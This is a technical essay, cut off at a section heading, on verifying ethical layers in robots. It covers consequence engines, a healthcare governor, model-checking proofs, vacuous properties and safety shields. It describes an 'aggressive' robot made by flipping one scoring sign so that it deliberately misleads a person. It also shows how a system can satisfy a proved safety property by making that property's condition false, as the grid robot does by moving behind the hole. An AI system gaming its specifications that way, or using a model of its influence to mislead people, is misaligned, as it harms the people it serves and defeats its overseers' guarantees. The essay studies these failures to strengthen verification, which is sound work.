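The experimenters took the idea from the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and takes bets on which cup it is under. An honest assistant that could see through the cups would point to the right one. In the laboratory version, two NAO humanoid robots shared an arena with two marked spots that served as buttons, which a robot pressed by walking onto them. The experimenters told the ethical robot which button was correct. The other robot, standing in for the human, set off towards one of the buttons without knowing whether it was the correct one. Pressing the correct button counted as a reward, and pressing the wrong one counted as a penalty.

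About once a second, the layer compared five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button. For each, it predicted where both robots would end up. It inferred the human's goal from her direction of movement and assumed the two robots would stop if they came within half a metre of each other. For pointing, it also assumed the human would drop her current goal and go to the button the robot pointed to.

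The layer therefore models the robot's influence on a person's goal, which neither Arkin's governor nor the earlier consequence engines did. It evaluates the condition "she will press the wrong button" separately for each action the robot could take, including how she would respond if the robot pointed.

The layer scored outcomes by distance from the wrong button, using the S-shaped curve from the group's earlier humanoid work. These are the scores for the human, calculated from the formula for buttons well over a metre apart.

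| Robot's action | Human heading for the wrong button | Human heading for the correct button |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Walk to the correct button | 0.08 | About 1.00 |
| Walk to the wrong button | About 0.92, if the robot gets there first | 1.00 |
| Point to the correct button | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Point to the wrong button | 0.08 | 0.08 |

If the person is heading for the wrong button, pointing to the correct one scores best. If she is already heading for the correct button, several actions score the same. In the experiments the robot then did nothing, but the published formula has no rule for ties, so a developer would have to add one.

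If the robot walks to the correct button and blocks her way, she never wins the reward, but the formula still scores the action at about 1.00 because it measures only how far she stays from the wrong button.

### Changing one line

The layer combines the human's score, q_h, and the robot's own score, q_r, into a single score q for each action. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that combines the scores and ran the game again.

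| Robot | Scoring line | Human starts towards the correct button | Human starts towards the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | q = q_h | Does nothing | Waves its arms and points to the correct button |
| Competitive | q = q_r | Goes to the correct button itself | Goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | q = −q_h | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The minus sign makes the aggressive robot choose the action that scores lowest for the human. When she is heading for the correct button, only pointing to the wrong one scores low. The layer predicts that this would mislead her only because it uses the same assumption that lets the helpful robot guide her.

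A robot that predicts its influence on people will therefore use those predictions to pursue whatever its evaluation rewards. An assessor who has confirmed that a layer models the robot's effect on people still has to read the line of code that scores outcomes, because a mistyped minus sign there would do as much damage as deliberate sabotage. Tests must also cover both of the human's starting choices. The helpful and aggressive robots each do nothing in one of the two conditions, and a robot tested only in that condition could look as if its layer were switched off.

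Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineering cannot prevent this kind of misuse. They considered making a robot check its ethical rules against a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but doubted this would stop a determined designer, and called for legislation.

They are probably right about determined designers, but this robot was easier to corrupt than it needed to be. The helpful version never points to the wrong button, and the layer is given the correct one, so a developer could remove pointing to the wrong button from the list of actions. Even with the minus sign in place, every remaining action would then score at least about 0.9 for a human heading for the correct button. The layer overrides the robot's behaviour only when the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.2, so it would not intervene. The robot would still fail to help someone heading for the wrong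 button, but it could not mislead anyone unless the programmer made a second change.

### If the person ignores the robot

No trial tested the assumption that a person would follow the robot's pointing, because the experimenters had programmed the proxy human to obey. The three runs of each condition do show that the aggressive robot will choose to mislead someone.

Suppose the human is walking towards the wrong button and ignores the robot when it points to the other one. A second later the layer compares the five actions again. Its assumption hasn't changed, so pointing still scores 1.00 and the robot points again. This continues until she presses the wrong button. Walking over to block her scores about 0.92 at the start, but it always ranks below pointing, and while the robot stands pointing she gets too close to the wrong button for it to intercept her.

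A layer could allow for this by giving pointing a probability of success. If she follows the robot's advice with probability p, pointing is better than blocking only if

p × 1.00 + (1 − p) × 0.08 > 0.92

which requires p to be more than about 0.9. With these scores, the robot should point only if people follow its advice at least nine times in ten. Nothing in the experiments gives an estimate of p for real people. Winfield points out that an elderly person may have a completely mistaken idea of how her care robot behaves and why. She might, for example, take the waving arms for a greeting.

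Winfield also describes experiments in which the robot does learn from a person's reaction, instead of assuming that everyone is unaware of the danger. The robot calls out "danger!", and if the proxy human replies "ok, understood", the robot reclassifies the proxy from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and lets it walk on towards the hazard.

But the robot's warning prompted the reply that ends its duty to intervene, so this is another self-altered condition. Whether the robot has discharged the duty depends on what the duty is for. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a robot in a smoker's home, which might confirm that he is aware of the dangers and then let him smoke. If the purpose is an informed choice, his answer discharges the duty. If the purpose is to keep someone with dementia away from a hot stove, an "ok, understood" said out of habit would end the duty while she was still in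 danger, and the robot would have evaded it.

### A governor that interrupts conversations

Arkin's healthcare governor is meant to influence people. Parkinson's disease can leave patients unable to move their faces normally, so carers misread what they feel and the relationship suffers. Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (2015), designed a robot to sit in on sessions between patients and carers and intervene when someone's dignity was at risk.

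The new governor uses if-then rules where the military governor used constraints, because it has to choose an action instead of granting or refusing permission. Its six rules are derived from clinical manuals and the literature on therapy.

| What the governor observes | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| The patient's voice stays well above its average level for a set time | Asks whether the patient is upset, or says "Let's calm down now" |
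| The patient uses more than a set number of foul words | The same |
| The patient talks over the carer, apart from murmurs such as "uh-huh" | The same |
| The patient stays silent for longer than a set time | Asks whether the patient feels bad, asks for an answer or tells a joke |
| The patient's seat stays empty for longer than a set time | Asks the patient to come back and finish the session |
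| The patient or carer is in a situation on a stored list of risks | Says that it isn't safe and asks them to stop |

The robot adds a gesture, such as turning its head towards the patient. If several rules apply, it deals with safety first. When a rule allows more than one remark, the software picks one at random.

All six conditions describe the present or the last few minutes, and no step in the design predicts how the patient will react. Instead, the governor keeps a short-term history. If it makes a remark and then detects the same violation again, it classes the remark as ineffective and stops using it. This improves on the button-game layer, which would keep pointing forever, but the governor can identify a bad remark only after making it. The anger rules share two remarks, and the paper doesn't specify what the robot should say once both have failed.

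The history can also record a failure as a success. Suppose a patient raises her voice because her carer keeps finishing her sentences. The robot tells her to calm down, and she stops talking. The shouting rule no longer applies, and since the shouting doesn't recur, the history contains no evidence against the remark. After a while the robot's own remark triggers the silence rule, and the robot asks her why she isn't saying much today. The remark also ended the robot's duty about shouting without fulfilling it, because the relationship that the rule exists to protect is now worse.

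The governor has a companion component, a healthcare version of Arkin's ethical adaptor. According to *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim's page about the project, this component compares the patient's shame with the carer's empathy and responds to a gap between them with gestures. An estimate of shame could help to distinguish a patient who has calmed down from one who has been humiliated into silence. But the governor's published rules contain no term for shame or empathy.

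The rules also leave out the carer's part in the quarrel. Arkin told Weng that the governor responds when either person starts to yell, but under the 2015 rules, except in matters of safety, only the patient's behaviour can trigger an intervention. If a carer shouted and the patient shouted back, the robot would respond only to the patient.

Adding a simulator like Winfield's might not solve the problem. Dennis and Fisher argue that simulation is not effective for establishing risks to a person's free will and autonomy. They also observe that a governor for conversations has more time to reason than an engine that must prevent an accident. The governor could use some of that time to check how a remark would affect more than the one measurement that prompted it.

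### What the tests of the governor measured

An occupational therapist with expertise in Parkinson's disease reviewed the first set of rules. The therapist wanted safety to take priority and asked the researchers to reword the interventions so that they did not blame patients. The second request concerns how patients might react to the robot's words, which the governor cannot predict.

The team then put the governor on a NAO robot and filmed four acted scenes: an angry outburst, a withdrawn patient, a patient leaving the session and a safety breach. They showed the videos to people aged 60 or over and interviewed them about whether the robot had responded appropriately. When Arkin spoke to Weng in February 2017, the researchers had not yet tested the governor with Parkinson's patients.

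*Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020), a review of research on such robots, reports that people who watched videos of a robot considered its safety intervention the most appropriate. The review notes that the robot always addressed the patient rather than the carer. It recommends that a robot give a subtle cue and leave the carer to put things right.

Interviews like these are a sensible way to find out which interventions people would accept. They provide no evidence of how the interventions affect a quarrel, because the people in the videos were acting. To find that out, the team would have needed to measure how loudly, how often and how willingly real patients spoke after the robot interrupted them, and compare this with sessions in which it kept quiet.

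### Robots that predict one another

The Bristol group's corridor experiment had far better measurements, though it again used robots in place of people. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018) reports that Christian Blum put six e-pucks in a corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide. One had a consequence engine and had to travel 2 metres to the far end. The other five represented pedestrians absorbed in their phones. They drove straight ahead at various speeds and turned away from obstacles.

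The engine counted an action as dangerous if another robot would come within 22 centimetres at any point in the simulation. For comparison, Blum repeated each run from the same starting positions with the engine off. The robot then drove straight for its goal and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something.

| Average per run | Real robots, engine off | Real robots, engine on | Simulated, engine off | Simulated, engine on |
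|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with another robot too close | 25.2% | 2.05% | 22.3% | 0.35% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

There were 54 real runs and 88 simulated ones of each kind. With real robots, the engine cut the time spent too close to others by more than 90 per cent, but the journey became 37 per cent longer and took 61 per cent more time. The measured figure for a robot coming too close was about 2 per cent, although Winfield later wrote that the likelihood "falls to zero".

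These results depend on an unusually good model of the other robots. The engine ran the same control code as the other robots, calibrated to their sensors and motors, and a motion-capture system gave it their positions. It could predict that one robot would turn away from a wall and make another turn too. Even so, the share of time in danger was about six times as high with real robots as in simulation, where the engine's predictions came from the same simulator that moved the robots. If small differences between real and simulated e-pucks can increase danger that much, a wrong assumption about how people behave could increase it much more. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* defends simple models on the grounds that researchers have successfully described some crowds with simple rules, such as people on a pavement or fleeing in a panic.

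The other robots also had little chance to react to the one with the engine, because their infrared sensors reached only a few centimetres and the engine tried to keep them 22 centimetres away. The engine succeeded largely because its robot stayed too far from the others to influence them.

The paper predicted that two robots running the engine at once would get in each other's way, though random noise would probably break the deadlock. The group's later pedestrian experiment confirmed this. Winfield describes five runs besides the simulated trials, and in one of them the robots "danced" because each wrongly predicted that the other would carry straight on.

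One remedy would be for each robot to simulate the other's engine as well as its movements. Winfield describes this as a possible design for robots of the same kind. It would take much more computing time. In the corridor, the engine ran about 9 simulations per cycle. If each of those included the other robot's own 9 simulations, there would be 81. Simulating about 10 seconds in each would take roughly 1.4 seconds in total, but a cycle lasts only half a second.

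Simulating the other robot's consequence engine might not work either, because the robot doing so still assumes that the other expects it to go straight. If both robots simulate each other's engines, both are wrong again, because each assumes the other reasons one step less than it does. A shared convention, such as always passing on the left, would be simpler and more reliable. An attentive pedestrian poses the same problem as a second engine, since she is also trying to predict what the robot will do.

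### Varying the assumptions about people

The layer in the button game assumes that people always do as the robot indicates, while the engine in the corridor assumes that they ignore the robot until they nearly collide with it. Each assumption worked because the experimenters programmed the other robots, which stood in for people, to match it. An assessor should list every such assumption in a layer, then change the people's behaviour to violate one assumption at a time.

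| Assumption | Change to make | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A person goes where the robot points | She ignores it, follows after a delay or does the opposite | The robot keeps pointing until a rescue is impossible |
| Her direction of movement shows her goal | She takes a curved route or stops to look round | The robot corrects someone who was right |
| She stops when the robot is half a metre away | She walks round it | The robot blocks her path and she reaches the danger anyway |
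| "Ok, understood" means that she has understood | She says it out of politeness | The robot abandons someone who still needs help |
| If a violation doesn't recur, the remark worked | The patient falls silent or leaves | The software records a failure as a success |
| The patient's average voice level is a normal one | She is already upset when the governor measures it in the first few minutes | The governor misses later shouting |
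| Others hold their course until they are close | A pedestrian sees the robot early and steps aside | Both keep turning the same way |

The tester must change only the person or proxy human and leave the layer's model unchanged. If the same setting controls both, the layer will predict each new behaviour correctly and pass every test. That could easily happen in the corridor software, where the internal simulator ran the other robots' actual code.

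Some assumptions are matters of degree, and a tester can vary them. In the button game, the tester could make the proxy human follow the robot's advice in 100, 90 and then 80 per cent of trials, and record how often it ends up at the wrong button. The tester could then compare the results with those for a version of the robot that always walks over and blocks the way. On the scores above, blocking should start to do better than pointing when compliance falls to about 90 per cent. If the layer still chooses pointing when compliance is 50 per cent, it needs some way to detect that its advice is being ignored.

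## What a formal proof about an ethical layer guarantees

A tester can try only some of the ways a person might behave. Model checking automatically explores every possible run of a program to see whether a stated property always holds, so it can rule out failures that testing might miss. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied it to the consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. They proved a safety property for two simulated humans, yet one of the two falls into the hole in most runs. Both can be true because the proof covers only the program they checked, the world they put it in and the exact property they stated.

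### The engine as two rules

The original engine was written in Python, but the model checker, AJPF, works on Java programs, so Dennis, Fisher and Winfield wrote a new engine. The whole prototype took them less than a week. AJPF explores the executions of the actual Java code, so the proof doesn't depend on the accuracy of a separate description of that code. But the proof doesn't cover the code that ran on the e-pucks. As Dennis and Fisher later explained, the new version replaced the robot's weighted scores with logical reasoning about outcomes. Suitable weights would give the e-pucks the same priorities, but the proof doesn't establish this.

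The new engine has two rules.

1. *Model applicable actions.* The engine simulates every action open to the robot and attaches the predicted outcomes to it, such as "human, hole".
2. *Evaluate outcomes.* The engine takes each type of actor in order of priority, humans before robots, and keeps only the actions with the least severe outcomes for that type.

Write s(t, a) for the total severity of action a for all actors of type t, and A for the set of actions that remain. The filter for type t keeps

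{a in A : s(t, a) ≤ s(t, b) for every b in A}

The robot's usual action selection then picks whichever remaining action leaves it closest to its goal. The example below applies the two filters, with the original danger scores, to a case in which the robot is the only danger to the human.

| Action | Danger to human | Danger to robot | After the human filter | After the robot filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
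| Ahead left | 0 | 0 | Kept | Kept |
| Ahead | 0 | 10 | Kept | Removed |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Removed | – |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | Kept | Kept |

The second filter removes "ahead", which the rule printed in 2014 would have left on the list. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield acknowledge a drawback of the strict order, which is that the engine cannot let the robot come slightly too close to a person to avoid its own destruction.

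### A hole in a 5 by 5 grid

Model checking of this kind needs a finite number of situations, so the arena is modelled as a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each human has a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The simulator predicts a fall whenever a human is on a square next to the hole, so the engine detects the danger only when that human is one move from falling.

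The researchers proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They couldn't prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because in several situations the hole lay between the robot and a human, and the robot could not drive straight to the human without falling in itself.

They then added a condition. They changed the environment so that it told the robot when a human was in danger and when the robot had a safe path to her. The robot's program made no use of this information, which was there only so that the property could refer to it. Let D mean that the robot believes the human is in danger, P that it believes it has a path to her, and F that it believes she has fallen. The published formula is then

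□(D ∧ P) → □¬F

where □ means "now and at every later moment" and → means "if … then". They reported a proof of this for human 1 and of the equivalent formula for human 2.

### Where the brackets go

In the printed formula, the first □ applies only to the condition. The paper's explanation begins "it is always the case that if", which suggests a □ in front of the whole formula. The slides of a later talk by Dennis, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, contain a third version.

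| Version | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | □(D ∧ P) → □¬F | If the human is in danger and within reach at every moment of the run, she never falls |
| Whole implication in brackets | □((D ∧ P) → □¬F) | If she is in danger and within reach at any moment, she does not fall then or later |
| Later slides | □(D → P) → □¬F | If she is within reach whenever she is in danger, she never falls |

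The formula as printed guarantees nothing in this grid. Its condition requires danger at every moment of a run, but the robot can't tell that a human is in danger until she has moved at least once. The condition is therefore false in every run, and the formula would be true even of a robot that ignored both humans.

The placement of the brackets is probably a misprint, because Dennis and Fisher put the whole implication inside them in an earlier proof about an aircraft, discussed below. Still, an assessor who receives a proof like this should ask for the file that went into the model checker, because the two placements rule out different behaviour.

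| Run in which the human falls | As printed | Whole implication in brackets | Later slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has a path to her throughout but ignores her | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| The robot has a path when the danger begins, then drives behind the hole | Allowed | Ruled out | Allowed |
| The robot drives behind the hole before the danger begins | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

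### How human 2 falls

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield also exported their model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In the model, Human 1 never falls, and Human 2 falls with probability 0.71875.

The cause is the robot's first move, which is always to the far corner because that is the closest it can safely get to its goal in one move. Nobody is in danger yet, so the engine allows the move. When human 2 later steps up to the edge of the hole, the hole is between her and the robot. P is false, so the guarantee does not apply, and she falls without the property being violated. The path condition is therefore a self-altered condition.

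Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had not expected the property to hold for both humans. If both approached the hole at once, the robot would have to leave one of them at risk, and the property should fail for that person. It held only because human 2 was always on the other side of the hole when this happened. They call this an artifact and attribute human 2's high risk to the move into the corner. They add that a random choice between equally good squares would have changed the outcome. That would probably have spread the risk over both humans without removing it.

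The 0.71875 figure is not an estimate for real robots, because the grid robot can cross the arena in one step and the physical trial with two proxy humans gave very different results.

A conditional property that holds because its condition is false is *vacuously* true. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the standard example: "every request is eventually acknowledged" is true of any system that never produces a request. To test for this, *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) turns the absence of the condition into a property of its own. For human 2 that would be

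□¬(D ∧ P)

or "she is never both in danger and within reach". If this holds as well, the guarantee for human 2 is empty. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now include a vacuity check as a standard step. The 2015 paper doesn't report one.

Even that check could miss the problem, because one rare run in which the robot had a path to human 2 would be enough to pass it. An assessor would learn more from the share of runs in which she is in danger and out of reach. If the proved property was the one with the whole implication in brackets, that share is at least 71.875 per cent. This is because human 2 must stand at the edge of the hole before she falls, and if the robot had had a path to her then, her fall would have violated the property.

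### Every combination of predictions

For their second proof, the researchers removed the grid. The engine had to choose among four abstract actions, and the environment could attach any combination of four outcomes to each: the human falls, the robot falls, the human has a collision, or the robot has a collision. That gives 2⁴ = 16 possible predictions for one action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four. AJPF explored every combination, and the researchers proved properties such as these:

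- If the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action.
- If the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole, then every other action would put the human in the hole, put the robot in the hole or involve the human in a collision.

This is a much better guarantee than the first because it shows that the two filters apply the intended priorities to any predictions of this form, wherever the robot is standing. The researchers seem to have weighed the two results the same way. When they announced *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* on their project's website in November 2014, they called the work "only preliminary". They claimed a proof of correct selection for the abstract scenario but mentioned only a probabilistic analysis for the more concrete one.

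The proof depends on the predictions being right. It also doesn't extend to crowds, because it assumes each kind of outcome can occur only once per action. The engine adds up the outcomes for all humans, so with the original scores, three low-speed collisions total 12 and one fall into the hole scores 10. Forced to choose, the engine would let one person fall to avoid bumping into three, which the first property forbids.

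The second proof would not have exposed the move into the corner either. Once the robot is behind the hole, the engine predicts the same outcome for human 2 whatever the robot does, and it may select any action. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield acknowledge that the engine simulates only a single action, so it cannot detect that an action may lead to a situation in which all the remaining options are unethical.

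### The least unethical plan

The earlier proof, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, concerned an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a BDI agent, a program that chooses plans based on explicitly stored beliefs, desires and intentions. The agent uses its ordinary plans, which the researchers assume to be ethical, until it has none left or the one it tried isn't working. It then requests others from a planner, which labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate. Each concern has a numerical rank, with higher numbers for graver concerns. The agent compares the plans' gravest violations first and works down the ranks until the plans differ.

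In the verified scenario, another aircraft is flying straight at the agent's aircraft. The Rules of the Air require a turn to the right, which doesn't help because the intruder keeps coming. The planner then produces three plans.

| Plan | Concerns it might violate (rank) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | The rule about turning right (2) |
| Return to base | Avoiding collisions with aircraft (4) |
| Make an emergency landing | The 500-foot rule (2), avoiding objects on the ground (3), avoiding collisions with aircraft (4) |

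In the example, the agent turns left, the intruder matches the turn, and the agent returns to base. For the proof, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so the model checker covered every order in which the plans might succeed or fail. Each property took 21 to 25 seconds to verify and involved 54 states. Together the properties show that if the agent's chosen plan violates some concern, every other plan it could still try violates one at least as grave.

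The abstract of the journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), claims only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The word "available" has the same role as the path condition in the grid. Once the agent has tried a plan for its current goal, it excludes that plan from the comparison. So when it returns to base and risks a collision, the much milder left turn, already tried, no longer counts. This is sensible if the left turn really failed, but the property would also hold if the agent had given up on it a few seconds too early.

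A later check has the same weakness. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe an aircraft that must make an emergency landing when any combination of four sites may be available. Model checking confirmed that it lands on a public road only if no empty field is available. An aircraft that had flown past its last empty field a minute earlier and then landed on a road would also satisfy this property.

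Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of property to verify. The first is that the program follows its ethical ordering. The proof with four abstract actions checks this, as does the proof for the layer that Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built later (*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*). The second is that the system gives the answer specified in advance as the right one for a scenario.

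They show why both are necessary with a smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a harmful effect as the means to a good one. It counted turning on the lights as slightly harmful (−1) because this used resources. People needed light to find their way out, so the lights were a means to getting them to safety (+10), and the system ruled out the evacuation. A property of the first kind would have held, because the program applied its principle correctly, but "always evacuate if there is a fire, day or night" fails and reveals the mistake.

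Properties of the second kind can also catch a robot that puts itself out of reach, if the scenario begins early enough. The landing check begins when the aircraft already has to land, so to catch the missed field it would have to begin earlier, while the aircraft could still reach the field.

### Stating the property so that the robot cannot escape it

Researchers in *reactive synthesis*, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, have studied the same problem in general form. Their specifications usually read "if the environment meets certain assumptions, the system meets its guarantees". Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win if none of his players is injured. He can keep his promise by winning, or by injuring a player himself in the last few minutes. Majumdar, Piterman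 and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that synthesis tools often produce programs that satisfy the specification by making the assumptions fail. Their own algorithm also requires the system to always leave the environment able to meet the assumptions.

One could add a similar requirement to the grid and forbid the robot to give up a path to either human. But the robot has to pass the hole to reach its goal, so it might never be allowed to go there, even if both humans stood still all day. Changing the condition is often better. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) has a useful criterion for this, the *ensurable* assumption, which no strategy of the controller can make false. "The robot has a path to the human" fails because the robot can make it false by driving behind the hole. "Nobody moves the hole" passes if the robot has no means of moving it.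 *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a way to compute the positions from which a system can falsify certain assumptions, which in the grid would include the robot's starting square.

A condition that depends only on the start of the run meets the criterion. Let K mean that, from the starting positions, the robot has some way of moving that keeps the human out of the hole whatever she does. The restated property is

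K → □¬(the human is in the hole)

The robot cannot make K false, because K's value is fixed before the robot moves. If K is true for human 2, the property fails, and the model checker should produce a run that includes the move into the corner. The restated property also refers to the human's actual position instead of the robot's beliefs. This difference didn't matter in the grid, where the environment gave the robot its beliefs, but a real robot that turned its camera away might never believe that anyone had fallen.

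With two humans, K should require that the robot has some way of moving that saves both. Otherwise, K could hold when the robot can save either human but not both, and then no robot could satisfy the property for each one separately. Weakening the guarantee to "at least one human survives" would be a mistake here, because human 1 never falls in the grid, so the robot there already meets that guarantee.

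If no choice of moves is certain to save both humans, the assessor can drop the requirement of certainty and compare probabilities. PRISM can also search all the possible choices of moves for the lowest probability of a fall. If waiting in the starting column would bring human 2's risk well below 0.71875 without raising human 1's, the difference is due to the robot's choice of moves.

A robot that works all day has no obvious starting position, so the developer must choose when to evaluate K. Waiting until the engine first predicts danger is too late, as human 2's fall shows. The start of a shift would work, and so would the moment someone enters the room, as long as the robot doesn't control the door.

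## Making the check look beyond the next action

The consequence engine simulates one action at a time, so it cannot detect when a harmless move will leave the robot without a good option later. A designer can extend the check by letting the layer generate its own plans, by allowing only actions that leave at least one acceptable action available afterwards, or by scoring the robot's behaviour over a whole period.

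### Letting the layer propose plans

In 2019, Bremner and colleagues added a planner to the ethical layer so that the layer could propose a rescue without changing the ordinary controller. Their layer has four modules.

1. The *simulation module* predicts the result of each task the controller proposes. It reports separate figures, such as how close the person and the robot would come to danger.
2. The *ethical decision module*, a BDI agent, checks those figures. If the person would come too close to danger under every proposed task, the agent records a belief that it needs new plans, and this belief triggers the planner.
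3. The *planner module* generates three further tasks, which the simulation module tests in the same way. The decision module then chooses from the full set.
4. The recorder, or *ethical black box*, logs positions, options, scores, beliefs and the rules the agent applied, with the time of each.

The decision module compares tasks on three measures in strict order, instead of using the single desirability score of the group's earlier humanoid robot. The first measure is the person's distance from danger, the second is the robot's distance from any place it has been told to go, and the third is the robot's own distance from danger. Two tasks count as equal on a measure if both pass its threshold. An instruction can therefore no longer make the robot choose the rescue that is less safe for the person, unless both rescues are safe enough.

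Each of the planner's plans is a single interception point on the person's predicted path, not a series of actions. This is as in the earlier humanoid robot, except that the first plan is now the earliest point the robot can reach in time.

Bremner and colleagues repeated the four tests of Asimov's laws with two NAO robots, and the ethical robot again followed the right priorities. They describe one representative trial of each test. In the rescue test, the robot chose between two objects and three interception points. Going to either object or to the furthest interception point would have let the proxy human come within 1.5 metres of the dangerous object. The robot chose the nearer of the other two points because it was less dangerous for the robot itself. The simulated walking times were wrong, so the robot approached from the side instead of waiting on the path, but the proxy human still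 stopped. A fifth test added a preference for arriving early, and the robot then reached the path before the proxy human did.

The ethical robot walked on to its own goal after each rescue, but no module had planned that second step. The layer ran again about once a second, and when it no longer predicted danger, the robot went back to pursuing the controller's goal. The design does not allow for a plan such as "start the errand, but turn back in time". If the robot has already walked out of reach, there is no reachable point for the planner to select.

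Simulating sequences of actions would remove this limit but would take much more computation. The e-puck engine could test 30 single actions every half second. Those actions form 900 ordered pairs, and simulating 10 seconds of each pair would have taken 15 seconds at the same speed.

The planner also relies on a rule of thumb that its developers wrote for this one situation. They concede that it does not generalise well, and suggest a statistical search through a wider range of plans. This would help in unfamiliar settings, but it might also find that locking the person in scores as highly as rescuing them.

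### What the proof of the decision module covers

Bremner and colleagues verified the decision module with AJPF, the model checker from the earlier proofs. They translated the module's Python code automatically, which ties the proof more closely to the robot's program than the rewritten engine did. The proof covers the choice between tasks for any combination of simulation results, but not the simulation or the planner.

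With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each property took less than a minute to check. With three, the researchers stopped the run after a week. They then assumed that if one task is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. This reduced the model to about 1.7 million states, and each of the three properties took between 64 and 76 hours to check. Without the assumption, the preferences could form a circle and the module might choose nothing.

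The researchers thought three tasks were enough because the planner adds three, but the robots in the rescue tests compared five. The result probably carries over to five, since the module compares tasks in pairs. An assessor should also ask for the verified formulas, because the printed property for Asimov's Third Law starts from danger to the human, whereas its explanation starts from danger to the robot.

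### Allowing only moves that keep an acceptable one available

A layer can look far ahead without generating plans if it works out in advance which situations the robot must never enter. Let S₀ be the set of situations in which nobody has come to harm. The software then removes situations in rounds:

Sₖ₊₁ = {s in Sₖ : the robot has an action in s that keeps it in Sₖ, whatever anyone else does}

The procedure stops when a round removes no situations. The layer allows an action only if every situation that could follow it is in the remaining set, W.

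Suppose a person is *h* steps from a hole and the robot is *r* steps from the place where it can block her. In each turn, the robot first moves one step closer to that place, moves one step further away or stays put. The person then takes one step towards the hole or stands still. Once the robot is in place, she cannot fall. With *h* from 1 to 3 and *r* from 0 to 4, there are 15 situations in S₀.

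| Person's steps from the hole | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | Stays | Stays | Out in round 1 | Out in round 1 | Out in round 1 |
| h = 2 | Stays | Stays | Stays | Out in round 2 | Out in round 2 |
| h = 3 | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Out in round 3 |

The first round removes the situations in which she could fall on this turn whatever the robot does. The second removes the situations from which the robot cannot avoid those already removed, and so on. Nine situations remain, and in all of them *r* is no greater than *h*.

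Suppose the person is three steps from the hole and the robot is two steps from its blocking place. If the robot moves away and she steps forward, *h* is 2 and *r* is 3, a state outside W. So the layer forbids the robot to move away but lets it wait. An engine that simulated only the next turn would predict no fall under any of the robot's moves, and would let it move away.

The result depends on which situations the designer removes at the start. The example removes any in which the person has fallen. If the designer instead removed only those in which the robot has broken the consequence engine's printed rule, all 15 situations would stay in the set, and the robot could leave. This is because the rule always permits some action, since it lets the robot carry on as normal when no action can help.

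### Shields for learning systems

Researchers call such a component a *shield*. They treat the problem as a game between the system and its surroundings, so they call the set W the shield's *winning region*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies shields to programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In one example, a car is heading for a cliff. The shield has to slow the car long before the edge, because beyond a certain point braking can't stop it in time.

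Their method computes the shield before learning starts, from a safety rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield can come before the learner, giving it a list of safe actions, or after it, replacing unsafe choices. In both positions it is meant to interfere only when necessary. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the standard construction as the most permissive winning strategy, which allows every action that stays inside the winning region.

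Newer shields can work with probabilities. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automatically generates a model from a small simulated grid world and computes the risk of every action in every state. In one grid, where the learner could slip into lava, the researchers tested risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Over five runs with each setting, the shielded learners earned high rewards early and had only a few accidents. Without a shield, the learner eventually did reasonably well at its task but kept having accidents throughout training. For a second grid, where an opponent could catch the learner, the researchers set the threshold to zero and assumed worst-case behavior from the opponent.

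A threshold above zero gives the robot more freedom. Suppose the person in the example steps forward on half of her turns. If the robot leaves when it is two steps from its place and she is three from the hole, and then comes straight back, she falls only if she steps forward three times running. The probability is 1 in 8. In general, if the robot is *h* − 1 steps away and moves off,

probability of a fall = (1/2)ʰ

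A threshold of 0.01 would let the robot do this when she is at least 7 steps from the hole, where the risk is 1 in 128. A threshold of 0.001 would require at least 10 steps. But a robot that took a 1 in 128 chance on 100 separate occasions would have about a 54 per cent chance of letting somebody fall at least once.

### What a shield costs

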